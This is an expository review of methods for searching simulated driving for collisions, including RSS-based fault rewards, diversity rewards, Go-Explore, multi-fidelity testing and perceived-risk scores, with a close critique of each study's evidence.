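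Sensor noise caused this collision, though, and the search controls that noise. The study limits each measurement error to values between 0 and 1, so errors can go in only one direction. Whether an engineer should worry about the collision depends on whether real sensors make such errors.

In one example from the search with the ordinary reward, the car slows down as a pedestrian approaches but keeps going, and the pedestrian walks into its side. The study counts the car as blameless because it did not move sideways. If the pedestrian had priority at this crosswalk, the full rules would have required the car to be able to stop before reaching it, and the car might be at fault. A traffic court might not blame the pedestrian for some of the collisions that the study sets aside as the pedestrian's fault.

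### Rewarding failures that look different

The second change needs a way to measure how different two failures are. Corso and colleagues compare paths. They cut each path into $n$ consecutive pieces and replace each piece by its average position, which makes runs of different lengths comparable. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the average positions for piece $i$ of two paths $p$ and $q$, the dissimilarity is the mean distance between them:

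$$D(p, q) = \frac{|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2| + \dots + |p_n - q_n|}{n}.$$

Two pedestrians who walk the same way along parallel lines 2 metres apart have a dissimilarity of 2. But if they walk the same line at different steady speeds, their dissimilarity is approximately zero, because each tenth of the run covers the same tenth of the path. The measure is therefore mostly insensitive to speed, even though speed can determine whether a car has time to brake.

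A failure with path $t_s$ then earns

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(t_s, t_i),$$

which is its average dissimilarity from $\mu$ earlier failures $t_i$, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$. The tester sets the largest number of failures to keep, and $\mu$ cannot exceed it. The rest of the reward is the ordinary one, including the final distance. With a large $\gamma$, the search will accept a less likely collision in return for a more unusual path, so it no longer looks purely for the most likely failure.

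The test scene had two cars and two pedestrians. The pedestrians start 3 metres from the centre of the lane, one on each side, and walk towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The first car is 20 metres from the crosswalk and drives at 11.1 metres per second. The second is 17 metres behind it and slightly faster, at 12.5. A failure occurs when the first car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car comes within half a metre of the first. (As printed, the pedestrian rule requires closeness in only one direction, lengthwise or sideways, so someone standing in the lane far ahead of the car would already count. Corso and colleagues presumably meant both.)

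They used Monte Carlo tree search this time, ran it for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for up to 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the ordinary reward, all 25 cases were essentially the same event, in which the first car stops well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walks up to the car. This may be because the ordinary reward uses the final distance. With the dissimilarity reward, the search also found four cases in which the car braked too little near the crosswalk and six in which the second car followed too closely. Both kinds of case could point to real defects in the driving model.

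This is better evidence than the result for fault, because the table counts something the search received no reward for. The dissimilarity formula does not include who caused a failure or whether it involved two cars, yet the failures differed in both respects.

The comparison is not entirely even, however, because the search returns the 25 failures with the highest total reward, and under the ordinary reward those are the most likely ones. The search may have found other types of failure but ranked them lower. A fairer comparison would select, from all the failures the ordinary search found, the 25 that differ most from one another.

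The 25 failures in each column are also not independent observations, since they come from a single search and each may be a small variation on the last. Corso and colleagues report only one trained network for each reward in the first experiment and one tree search for each in the second, so another random start could have produced different counts. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, again found more varied failures at a crosswalk than the ordinary method did. This gives the earlier result some support, although both researchers had also worked on the first study and used the same kind of solver.

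The result counts slightly against the idea that knowledge of driving helps the search. The study presents both rewards as ways of adding such knowledge, but only RSS contains any. The other reward, the average distance between two paths, would work just as well for boats or warehouse robots.

### Putting the two rewards together

Corso and colleagues left combining fault and variety to future work. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) did so with much more capable driving software in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They tested two systems in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. One was CARLA's built-in driver, which receives exact information about surrounding traffic. The other was Interfuser, a neural network that drives using four cameras and a laser scanner and was second in CARLA's public ranking at the time. Each system had to cross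 a pedestrian crossing and turn left across oncoming traffic.

Their reward adds the RSS share instead of subtracting it, which supports the suspicion about the earlier minus sign. It also keeps the term for the distance between the car and its attacker, which guides the search when no danger is near. Fault is no longer required, because a blameless collision still earns points for differing from earlier ones, but a higher RSS share adds to those points.

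To measure variety, they compare speeds as well as positions using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to find their best match. They train 100 attackers one after another and keep the 15 scenarios that differ most from each other. Later attackers receive a higher reward for collisions unlike those already in the collection.

The share of steps in a run that RSS marks as critical nearly doubled, from 1.79% with the ordinary reward to 3.55% with the full method, but it is still small. The text describes a critical step as an improper response by the car, but the printed formula counts every step at which either the lengthwise or the sideways distance is unsafe. Under that formula, even calmly overtaking a car in the next lane would produce critical steps.

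The proportion of accidents for which the car was to blame is a better test, because Cai and colleagues also considered right of way when they assigned blame. They report an average improvement of up to 16.33% over the comparison methods. Without a fault reward, the car was already at fault in about half of the accidents in the left-turn test and nearly 90% of those at the pedestrian crossing. They attribute the higher figure to pedestrians being too slow to threaten a fast car. In the 2019 study, however, most crosswalk collisions were not the car's fault. The two studies used different driving software, simulators and rules for blame, and including right of way may account for part of the gap.

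Cai and colleagues also tested each part of their reward separately. Adding the fault term noticeably increased the number of collisions that revealed a weakness in the car. Adding the variety term then reduced that number slightly, so the two aims conflict somewhat. Most of the gain in variety came from keeping the collection of past scenarios, and the variety term alone added a moderate amount. The method still controls only one attacker at a time and needs new training for every scene.

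### Objections to RSS as a measure of fault

One set of objections concerns the physics. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that a car on a real road has no exact figure for how hard the car in front can brake, and may not have one for its own braking ability on a wet or sloping road either. Assuming the worst everywhere would make following distances longer than any passenger would accept.

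They also found collisions that the safe-distance formula misses. Suppose two cars drive at 20 metres per second. The front car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the rear car at 8, after a response time of one second. Ignoring any acceleration, the formula gives

$$20 + \frac{20^2}{16} - \frac{20^2}{8} = -5,$$

so the safe distance is zero. The rear car would indeed come to rest 5 metres short of the front car's stopping point, if it could pass through the front car on the way. During the response time the gap shrinks by 2 metres, and it shrinks by another 2 before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed. The real minimum is 4 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so it does not cover this case.

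Koopman and colleagues propose an extended formula that does. They also suggest dividing the uncertain road conditions into narrow sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, with separate limits for each. One of them, Weast, worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, so these changes come partly from the side that promotes RSS. The uncertainty matters less in a simulator, because the tester sets the friction and braking values.

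A more basic objection is that breaking a rule is not the same as causing harm. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from the proper response and other road users benefit. The RSS rule about avoiding accidents only partly answers this objection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow an evasive manoeuvre only if it also respects the basic proper response, so the rule does not excuse a driver who breaks a basic rule to protect someone else.

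Under RSS, some accidents are also nobody's fault, as its inventors acknowledge. Suppose a car is following a van that swerves at the last moment around a vehicle stopped in the lane, and the car hits the stopped vehicle. The car was entitled to assume that the van was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead, and the van was not part of the collision. A search that counts only the car's own violations would discard this accident, although an engineer would probably want to see it.

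Finally, someone has to choose the numbers that RSS uses. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues largely agree and want regulators to set the values. If a car had to assume that the one in front could stop instantly, it would have to treat all moving traffic as standing still, and normal driving would be impossible. Mobileye's *Digitizing the Social Contract for Safer Roads* adds that the unwritten rules human drivers follow are vague and nearly impossible to enforce, so explicit assumptions are an improvement even if people disagree about them.

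That is a reasonable defence of RSS as a standard for driving, but a tester who uses it to sort collisions still has to find out how much the verdicts depend on the settings. The tester can check this without rerunning the simulator, by applying RSS to the same recorded collisions with several response times and braking limits. Corso and colleagues report results for only one set of values.

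## Finding collisions without a distance signal

The rewards in the crosswalk studies included hand-designed measurements that had flaws. With a more complicated system, a tester may not know what counts as "closer to failure." In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer therefore removed the distance term from the crosswalk reward and tried to make up for its absence with a better search algorithm, Go-Explore, which was developed for video games with rare rewards.

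### How a reward for likely moves can mislead

The best run stays the same without the distance term, because the term never affected runs that end in a collision. But removing it changes what the search can learn before it finds a collision. Suppose a run loses 10,000 points if it ends without a collision, and also loses $M$ points at each step, where $M$ measures how unusual the moves were. In run A, the pedestrian walks normally and ends up 10 metres from the car. In run B, the pedestrian dawdles in front of the car and ends up 2 metres away, with $M = 2$ at each of 20 steps.

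| Reward | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| With the distance term (1,000 points per metre) | −20,000 | −12,040 |
| Without it | −10,000 | −10,040 |

The term makes B look far better than A, so the search tries more runs like B. Without it, A looks slightly better, and the learner makes the pedestrian behave more and more normally. This leads away from every collision if nobody gets hit when everyone behaves normally.

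*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls a reward sparse if it arrives only after a long and precise sequence of actions, and deceptive if following it leads away from the goal. Without the distance term, the crosswalk reward can be both sparse and deceptive.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has already reached. It groups similar situations into cells and stores, for each cell, a list of moves that leads there. At first the pool contains only the starting situation. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

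1. It picks a cell from the pool, usually favouring cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. It returns to that cell without trying anything new on the way.
3. It explores from there with random moves.
4. It adds any new cells to the pool, and if it has found a better way to a known cell, it replaces the stored list.

The second step is the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which mixes random changes into every run. If a promising situation lies 30 exact moves from the start and the learner changes each move with a probability of 5%, it gets back there in $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, of its attempts. If the situation lies 100 moves away, it gets back in only 0.6% of them. Go-Explore can instead reset the simulator to the stored situation or replay the stored moves. This requires a simulator that always responds to the same moves in the same way, as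 the crosswalk simulator does.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. The best earlier methods averaged about 11,500 points. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 when its cells were coarse, shrunken versions of the screen image. When the cells instead recorded the character's position, the room, the level and where the character had found its keys, the average rose to 666,474.

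That is a fifteenfold gain from knowledge of the game, which weakens the case that a better search can do without such knowledge. Go-Explore still needs someone to decide which situations count as different, even though it doesn't need to be told which ones are close to success. At a crosswalk, cells based on the positions of the pedestrian and the car would separate a near miss from a wide one. A tester who chose those cells would be building into them some of the knowledge that would otherwise go into the reward.

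### Improving a failure from the end backwards

The exploring phase finds a collision partly by chance, so the path to it may contain many unusual moves that contribute nothing. Go-Explore's second phase can remove these moves with the backward algorithm from Salimans and Chen (2018). *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* uses one recorded run in which the game character reaches a key. The learner starts right in front of the key, where a single jump is enough. Once it succeeds often enough, the algorithm moves the starting point a little further back along the recording, to halfway up a ladder and later to the near side of a skull the character has to jump over. Each time, the learner only has to find a way to the previous starting point, because it can already finish from there.

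In a search for failures, the recording is a collision the search has already found. The learner starts just before the impact, where a collision is easy to reach, and can look for more plausible last moves. It then repeats this from earlier and earlier points. The recording guides the learner, so this phase needs no distance signal either.

Koren and Kochenderfer found that the backward algorithm also improved collisions from the other solvers. This could be especially useful for removing the sensor noise that tree search leaves in its collisions. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, extended the algorithm to use several recordings, picking one at random for each training run. A search can produce its own recordings with little effort, whereas Salimans and Chen had assumed that recordings were hard to obtain because people had to make them.

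### Three crosswalk scenarios

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with the two solvers from the 2018 study, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. They used an easy scenario with the distance signal and two harder ones without it. The two harder scenarios differed in their horizon, the number of steps in a run.

| Scenario | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning | Go-Explore |
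|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: distance signal | collision found | collision found, the likeliest of the three | collision found |
| Medium: no signal, short horizon | collision found | none within 100 iterations | collision found |
| Hard: no signal, long horizon | none found | none within 100 iterations | collision found |

Deep reinforcement learning went from the best solver to the worst, which fits the explanation above. It follows the reward more closely than the other solvers, so its performance depends most on whether the reward is helpful or misleading. Tree search tries many random branches and can find a collision by chance if the runs are short enough.

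But the easy scenario differed from the others in more than the signal. The pedestrian started 4 metres away instead of 6, and average behaviour was enough to cause a crash. With the speeds and distances of the original crosswalk scene, a pedestrian who starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane and keeps walking is in the car's path when it arrives. One who starts 6 metres away is still 1.6 metres short of the centre, so a car 1.8 metres wide would miss them.

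In the easy scenario, the reward for likely moves therefore leads directly to a collision, and deep reinforcement learning might have found one without the distance term. In the other two, the same reward may lead away from a collision. To isolate the effect of the distance term, one would have to run the near start without it and the far start with it. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (Koren, 2021) released software for this, the open-source AST Toolbox, which includes all three solvers.

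The comparison between solvers within each scenario is sounder. All three solvers faced the same problem in the hard scenario, and only Go-Explore solved it. This shows that a search can find collisions at a crosswalk without a distance signal, but distance is easy to measure there. The method would be most useful for systems where nobody can write down a good signal, and the experiment did not test such a system. The experiment also kept the model of how pedestrians normally move, which, like a distance signal, is domain knowledge.

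### Carrying failures into a slower simulator

The backward algorithm can also use collisions found in one simulator to search for collisions in another. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched a simple, fast simulator for collisions. They then used each collision as the recording for the backward algorithm in a more detailed and much slower simulator. The recorded moves may no longer cause a collision there, because the two simulators differ, for example in how finely they divide time. But they usually come close, and the learner can adjust them to produce one.

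In their case studies, this took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. They also tried it on DriveSim, Nvidia's industrial simulator, where it found a failure in 4,060 steps and about 10 hours, or nearly nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 800,000 steps that deep reinforcement learning needed for the simplest crosswalk scenario in 2018 would take 82 days.

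The DriveSim run was a proof of concept in which the car still used the simple driving formula. It shows that the method works with a slow simulator, but not that it finds failures in serious driving software. The method can also miss failures that depend on something the simple simulator leaves out, such as how a laser scanner detects a pedestrian, because the first search has no recording of them to pass on.

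*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) chooses between a fast simulator and a detailed one for each scenario. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether the car fails. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator only if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested the method on two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles, in three scenarios, one of which has a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gain. The method makes the search more efficient, but the search still relies on a guidance signal, such as the smallest distance between the car and other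 road users, and the paper leaves open whether it could work without one.

### When distance is the misleading signal

A distance signal can also miss collisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2023 experiment by Haq and colleagues, who had reported that reinforcement learning beat random testing of TransFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car. In the original experiment, the random tests relied on computed distances, which often stayed slightly above zero even when the simulator's sensors registered a collision. When the sensors were used to detect collisions for both methods, the results were statistically indistinguishable.

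Giamattei and colleagues then tried a stronger learner, which controlled the weather, a pedestrian and the vehicle in front of the tested car. Its reward at each step was one divided by the distance between the two vehicles, and it received a million points for a collision between them. They ran it for four hours at a time, 20 times on each of three routes. On the straight and right-turn routes, it found about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the left-turn route, it reduced the distance but found fewer collisions than random testing.

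The vehicles' paths explain why. TransFuser typically crashed when the vehicle in front stopped with its tail still in the lane, often after hitting an obstacle. On the left-turn route, such an obstacle stood straight ahead, and random steering commands mostly cancelled out, so the vehicle in front drove into it. The learner earned points at every step by steering back towards the tested car, which hardly ever caused a crash. The experiment shows that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily bring a collision closer, but it had no version that rewarded only collisions, so it can't show how the same learner would have done without the distance signal.

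*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) reports a learner that exploited its distance signal. The learner controlled a simulated factory worker and had to get the worker hit by a mobile robot. While the robot was moving, each step earned $e^{-d}$ points, where $d$ is the distance in metres, and a collision earned between 100 and 200, depending on severity. At half a metre, a step earns 0.61 points, so about 165 such steps earn more than the least severe collision if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The learner often had the worker move in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, move away so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out.

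Huck and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the distance measure but rewarding only the highest value of the whole run, once, at the end. They no longer saw this behaviour. The new version found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons, against 19 for the old one, and average computing time fell by between 19% and 61%.

### Getting the signal from the requirement

Testers sometimes don't need to design a signal because the requirement already contains one. If a car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, a run with a top speed of 119.6 has a margin of 0.4. Software can compute such margins, called robustness values, from any requirement written in a suitable formal language. For "the car must not touch the pedestrian", the natural margin is the distance between them.

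In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) had a language model propose test inputs and showed it the margins of earlier runs. Given only numbered inputs and margins, a small model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed requirement, and it failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also included the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the model always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. A larger model succeeded on its first simulation every time, before it had seen any margins. Here domain knowledge replaced the guidance signal, whereas Go-Explore attempts the reverse. On a task with five cars following one another, however, the extra information reduced the small model's successes from ten out of ten to five.

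The best evidence for relying on a better search comes from requirements about which gear a car is in. Gears change in whole steps, so many different runs have the same margin, which gives a search little direction. On two such requirements, the larger language model found no violation within its limit of 100 simulations. Random sampling found a violation in only one of ten attempts on one requirement and three of ten on the other, after more than 900 simulations on average. FReaK, a tool that builds a simplified mathematical model from the runs and calculates which input should come closest to a violation, succeeded every time, with averages of 8.7 and 2.4 simulations. It still used the margins, but it could make progress where they were nearly useless to the other methods.

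Language models can also write the signal. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one to write reward functions for three types of highway and roundabout accident in which the tested car was at fault. These rewards, refined by a second learned reward, produced the intended accident more often than a hand-designed reward in 31 of 36 settings. The comparison favours *AED* because the hand-designed reward did not target any particular type of accident. A person still chose the best of the model's six candidate rewards for each accident type by watching videos of the resulting accidents.

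## Danger as judged by people and by forecasts

A neural network can also learn a guidance signal from people's judgements of danger. People can often tell that a moment in traffic is dangerous without being able to say what gap or speed makes it so. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used such a network to guide adaptive stress testing on a simulated highway.

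Du and Driggs-Campbell needed a new reward because the ordinary one requires a probability for every action in the car's surroundings. On their simulated highway, each vehicle chooses between five manoeuvres: changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, accelerating, braking and carrying on. A bell curve gives a probability for an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, but not for a lane change, which also depends on what nearby drivers are doing. They therefore left likelihood out, and their search looks for crashes that follow many dangerous moments instead of the most likely crash. They expected engineers to learn more about the car's weaknesses from these crashes.

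### Critical states from the car's estimates and from people

They tried two definitions of a dangerous moment, or critical state. One comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, and uses the robot's own estimates. Many learned driving policies estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward they expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A state is critical if a few actions have a high value and most have a much lower one. As a reward for the search, this becomes

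$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \text{average}_a\, Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the car follows another at a comfortable distance, with vehicles on both sides. Carrying on has a value of 10, and the other four actions have a value of 0 because they might cause a crash. The score is $10 - 2 = 8$, although nothing dangerous is happening. If a crash is unavoidable, all five actions have a value of 0, so the score is 0 despite the extreme danger. Du and Driggs-Campbell pointed out both problems before running the experiment. The score also requires access to the car's internal estimates, which are unavailable in a black-box test.

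For the other definition, people labeled recorded states as dangerous or not. The recordings came from random simulation and from searches with a simple distance reward, which supplied more dangerous examples. A Bayesian neural network learned to predict the labels from the tested car's action, the actions of the vehicles around it, and the positions and speeds of the five closest. Such a network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value, so its predictions for the same state vary from run to run, and they vary more where the prediction is more uncertain.

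Let $\mu$ be the average of these answers, each a probability of danger between 0 and 1, and $\sigma^2$ their variance. The reward is

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure occurs} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \\ (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $h(s)$ is a score based on the distance to the next vehicle ahead in the same lane, and $\beta$ is a weight that brings the two parts to a similar size. When the network is unsure, the search relies less on the learned judgement and more on distance.

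The shift is smaller than it looks, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. If the answers cluster around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learned judgement has 99% of the weight. If half the answers are 0 and half are 1, the network's uncertainty is at its maximum, and the learned judgement still has 75% of the weight.

The printed formula also defines $h(s)$ as the distance itself, which would reward the search for keeping vehicles apart. Du and Driggs-Campbell expected the distance score to lead to unsafe following distances, so their software probably rewards short gaps.

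### Checking the labels with RSS

The test used a straight three-lane highway with 40 vehicles and a car driven by a policy trained to go fast without hitting anything. Monte Carlo tree search looked for failures by choosing one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight vehicles closest to the car, which gives $5^8$, or 390,625, combinations at each step. The search used three rewards: distance alone, the value-based score, and the human labels combined with distance.

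Du and Driggs-Campbell then calculated what share of the steps in each failure were unsafe under RSS. This share was only slightly higher with the value-based score than with the distance reward. The human labels raised it noticeably in both starting configurations tested, with the median rising from 21% to 32% in one of them.

People also labelled the states in the failures. The search with human labels produced more states that people called dangerous, but this is weak evidence because the search was rewarded for producing them. RSS is a better check because it played no part in the labelling or the reward. If the network had wrongly learned that every lane change is dangerous, the search would produce many lane changes and score well by its own measure, but the RSS share would not rise unless those lane changes also left too little room.

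RSS is not completely independent of the human labels, since short gaps affect both. But short gaps also affect the distance reward, so this overlap should have helped the baseline at least as much.

The result is about the quality of the failures. Every run in the comparison ended in a failure, and the study does not report whether the labels sped up the search for them. It also describes the RSS measure both as the share of unsafe states and as the share of improper responses, but the car would be at fault only for improper responses.

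The example runs suggest that the car was often to blame. With the distance reward, it followed too closely at high speed and changed lanes into a gap that was too small. With the value-based score, it twice cut in front of another vehicle and forced it to brake. In the run from the search with human labels, the car both followed closely and cut in, at higher speeds and with smaller gaps. These are single examples from one driving policy, and the study does not report how many people supplied the labels or how often they agreed.

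### Forecasting which near misses could become crashes

Labelling takes human effort and records only what happened, whereas a forecast can estimate what would have happened if another vehicle had been slightly faster. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) introduces Foresee, a tool based on this idea. It looks for near misses in simulated drives where the car did not fail, then tests variations of them.

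Foresee first finds the moments when another vehicle came within 10 metres of the car, or a pedestrian within 50. It then checks whether their paths crossed. If they did not, it makes small changes to the car's speed and turning rate and checks whether any resulting path comes within 2 metres of the other road user. It ranks the moments by this risk, cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top few, and runs four altered copies of each clip. The alterations replace a nearby road user with a different model, such as a faster car, or give the closest vehicle a random steering angle.

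The forecast is calculated from positions and speeds, without machine learning. Naziri and Stocco compared it with choosing moments at random and with SelfOracle, which trains a network to compress and reconstruct camera images from normal driving. A poor reconstruction means the scene is unfamiliar, and SelfOracle treats unfamiliar scenes as risky. All three methods used the same clipping and alterations, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the moments were chosen.

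They tested Interfuser and TransFuser in CARLA, on 103 and 111 routes that the systems had completed without a failure. With 10-second clips and up to four moments per route, the average number of collisions over three repetitions was:

| How the moments were chosen | Interfuser (1,116 tests) | TransFuser (695 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

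Across Interfuser and TransFuser together, Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from Interfuser. For TransFuser, the difference from random choice was very small compared with the variation in the results.

Naziri and Stocco also tested clips around every second of Interfuser's drives, which took about 43 days of computing over three repetitions. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions with 10-second clips. Foresee found about 40% of them, but it found 14.6 collisions per hour, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

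A simpler version of Foresee used only its first step, which finds road users that come close. For Interfuser, it found 30 collisions from 335 moments, while the full version found 93 from 274. For TransFuser, it found more collisions than the full version (34 against 28) but needed more than twice as many moments. Although Naziri and Stocco call the simpler version a proximity ranking, it takes moments in the order they occur, not the closest first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that forecasting is better than choosing the moments when road users are closest.

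They also combined Foresee with DriveFuzz, a tester that alters whole scenarios, guided by the car's physical state and traffic rules. DriveFuzz ran first, and Foresee then worked on the drives in which DriveFuzz had found nothing. Over two rounds, DriveFuzz found 33 failures in Interfuser, and Foresee added 31 that DriveFuzz had missed. For TransFuser, the numbers were 37 and 17. This experiment did not test randomly chosen clips for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the extra tests rather than the forecast.

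Many of the collisions may not have been the tested car's fault. About three quarters of the collisions in the table's last row were sideways collisions with other vehicles. Foresee draws the closest vehicle's new steering angle from the simulator's full range, so that vehicle can swerve into the tested car. The study has no rule for deciding which vehicle was at fault.

The results with Apollo, an industrial driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, are easier to interpret. In 21 of the 30 failures Foresee found, the car hit an object beside the road. When another vehicle moved into its lane, Apollo planned a sharp manoeuvre to avoid it, began to weave, and sometimes drifted off the road into a wall or a pole. An engineer can work on this problem whether or not the other vehicle should have moved into the lane.

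### A perceived-risk score that nobody rated

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks recorded scenes of real traffic by risk so that engineers can use the riskiest ones for tests. The method multiplies a score for the risk a driver perceives by a score for the physical severity of a crash.

The perceived part comes from Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. They describe a driver's belief about where something might happen as a field that spreads out in front of the car. In the version that Xiong and colleagues use, its strength at a distance $s$ ahead and $y$ to the side is

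$$a(s)\, e^{-y^2/(2w^2)}.$$

The height $a(s)$ falls to zero at a distance that increases with speed, and the width $w$ grows with distance and steering. A vehicle straight ahead therefore counts for more than one off to the side. The severity part increases with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

Kolekar and colleagues found that a simulated driver who keeps this kind of risk below a threshold behaves much like people do in seven situations, including curves, overtaking and oncoming traffic. This supports the field as a model of how people drive. But Xiong and colleagues did not have people rate their scenes. They calculated the risk with their formula and trained a neural network to predict it from the preceding movements, so the network learned to reproduce the formula rather than human judgements.

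They trained the network on one collection of traffic recordings and tested it on another, FLUID. In the table, AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen scene labelled dangerous above a randomly chosen scene labelled safe, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | AUC | Labelled dangerous in the top 100 | Labelled dangerous in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.493 | 72% | 59% |
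| Time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it | 0.501 | 67% | 58% |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 0.676 | 98% | 73% |
| PODAR, an earlier collision-risk model | 0.726 | 89% | 77% |
| Perceived and physical risk combined | 0.792 | 95% | 80% |

The combined score did best overall, but the simple time gap did slightly better in the top 100. The first two scores ranked scenes no better than chance, yet almost 60% of their top 1,000 were labelled dangerous. This suggests that about 60% of all scenes had that label, so 80% is a smaller improvement than it first appears.

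The bigger problem is that the labels are only thresholds on two physical measures, though Xiong and colleagues describe the labelled scenes as truly dangerous. The labels come from *FLUID*, for which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) filmed three intersections in a Chinese city from a drone. They recorded a conflict between two vehicles when time to collision was below 2 seconds and the gap between their arrivals in the same area was below 4 seconds. The test shows that the combined score can predict which scenes meet those thresholds, but not that it predicts crashes or what drivers perceive. The study also ran no driving software, so it found no failures.

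### Where people and physical measures disagree

People's ratings suggest that the original risk field is a poor substitute for human perception of risk. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed short videos of motorway driving to 2,164 people, who rated the most dangerous moment in each clip. The researchers used 141,628 ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during 105 events. They then tested how well three models predicted these curves for events not used to fit the models. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error was 2.12 for the risk field and 1.62 for a model from *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), which uses the difficulty of avoiding a possible collision. A neural network trained on the curves had an error of 0.51.

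All three were fitted to the same events, but the network had an advantage because it is much more flexible than the two formulas. The curves are also estimates, since each person gave only one number per clip. He et al. checked the method against continuous ratings from 25 people in a driving simulator and found a mean error of 0.29. Xiong et al. changed the risk field, which might make it match people better, but they did not test this.

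Fixed formulas do badly, perhaps partly because people pay attention to different things as an event unfolds. The network's predictions depended more on closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash while perceived risk was rising, and more on spacing and the car's own speed while it was falling, even at the same level of risk. This pattern describes how the network makes its predictions, and people may reach their ratings differently.

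People also notice dangers that a narrow measure leaves out. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives, some of them in virtual reality. Such tests usually measure whether the car leaves its lane, and people generally rated drives that stayed in the lane as safer. But they rated drives that left the lane as much less safe if there were obstacles around, although a lane departure counts as the same failure with or without obstacles. The measure also misses failures such as running a red light while staying in the lane.

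One weakness of human ratings is that participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed, and one said so about a drive in which the car still ended up off the road. A tester who trains a network on such ratings would have to give raters the same amount of control in every drive, or the network may learn how much control they had instead of how dangerous the scene was.

None of these studies compared human judgement with physical measures as predictors of the same system's failures. Du and Driggs-Campbell come closest, but all the runs they compared had ended in failure. Naziri and Stocco tested how well physical measures predict failures by training a classifier on the minimum time to collision, distance and relative speed in near misses from the exhaustive search. They used it to predict which near misses would become collisions after small changes. Depending on the type of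 scenario, only 12% to 41% of the near misses it flagged became collisions. Some collisions developed from encounters with a time to collision above 30 seconds.

According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), on real roads many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the link between such encounters and crashes varies with the place and the chosen threshold.

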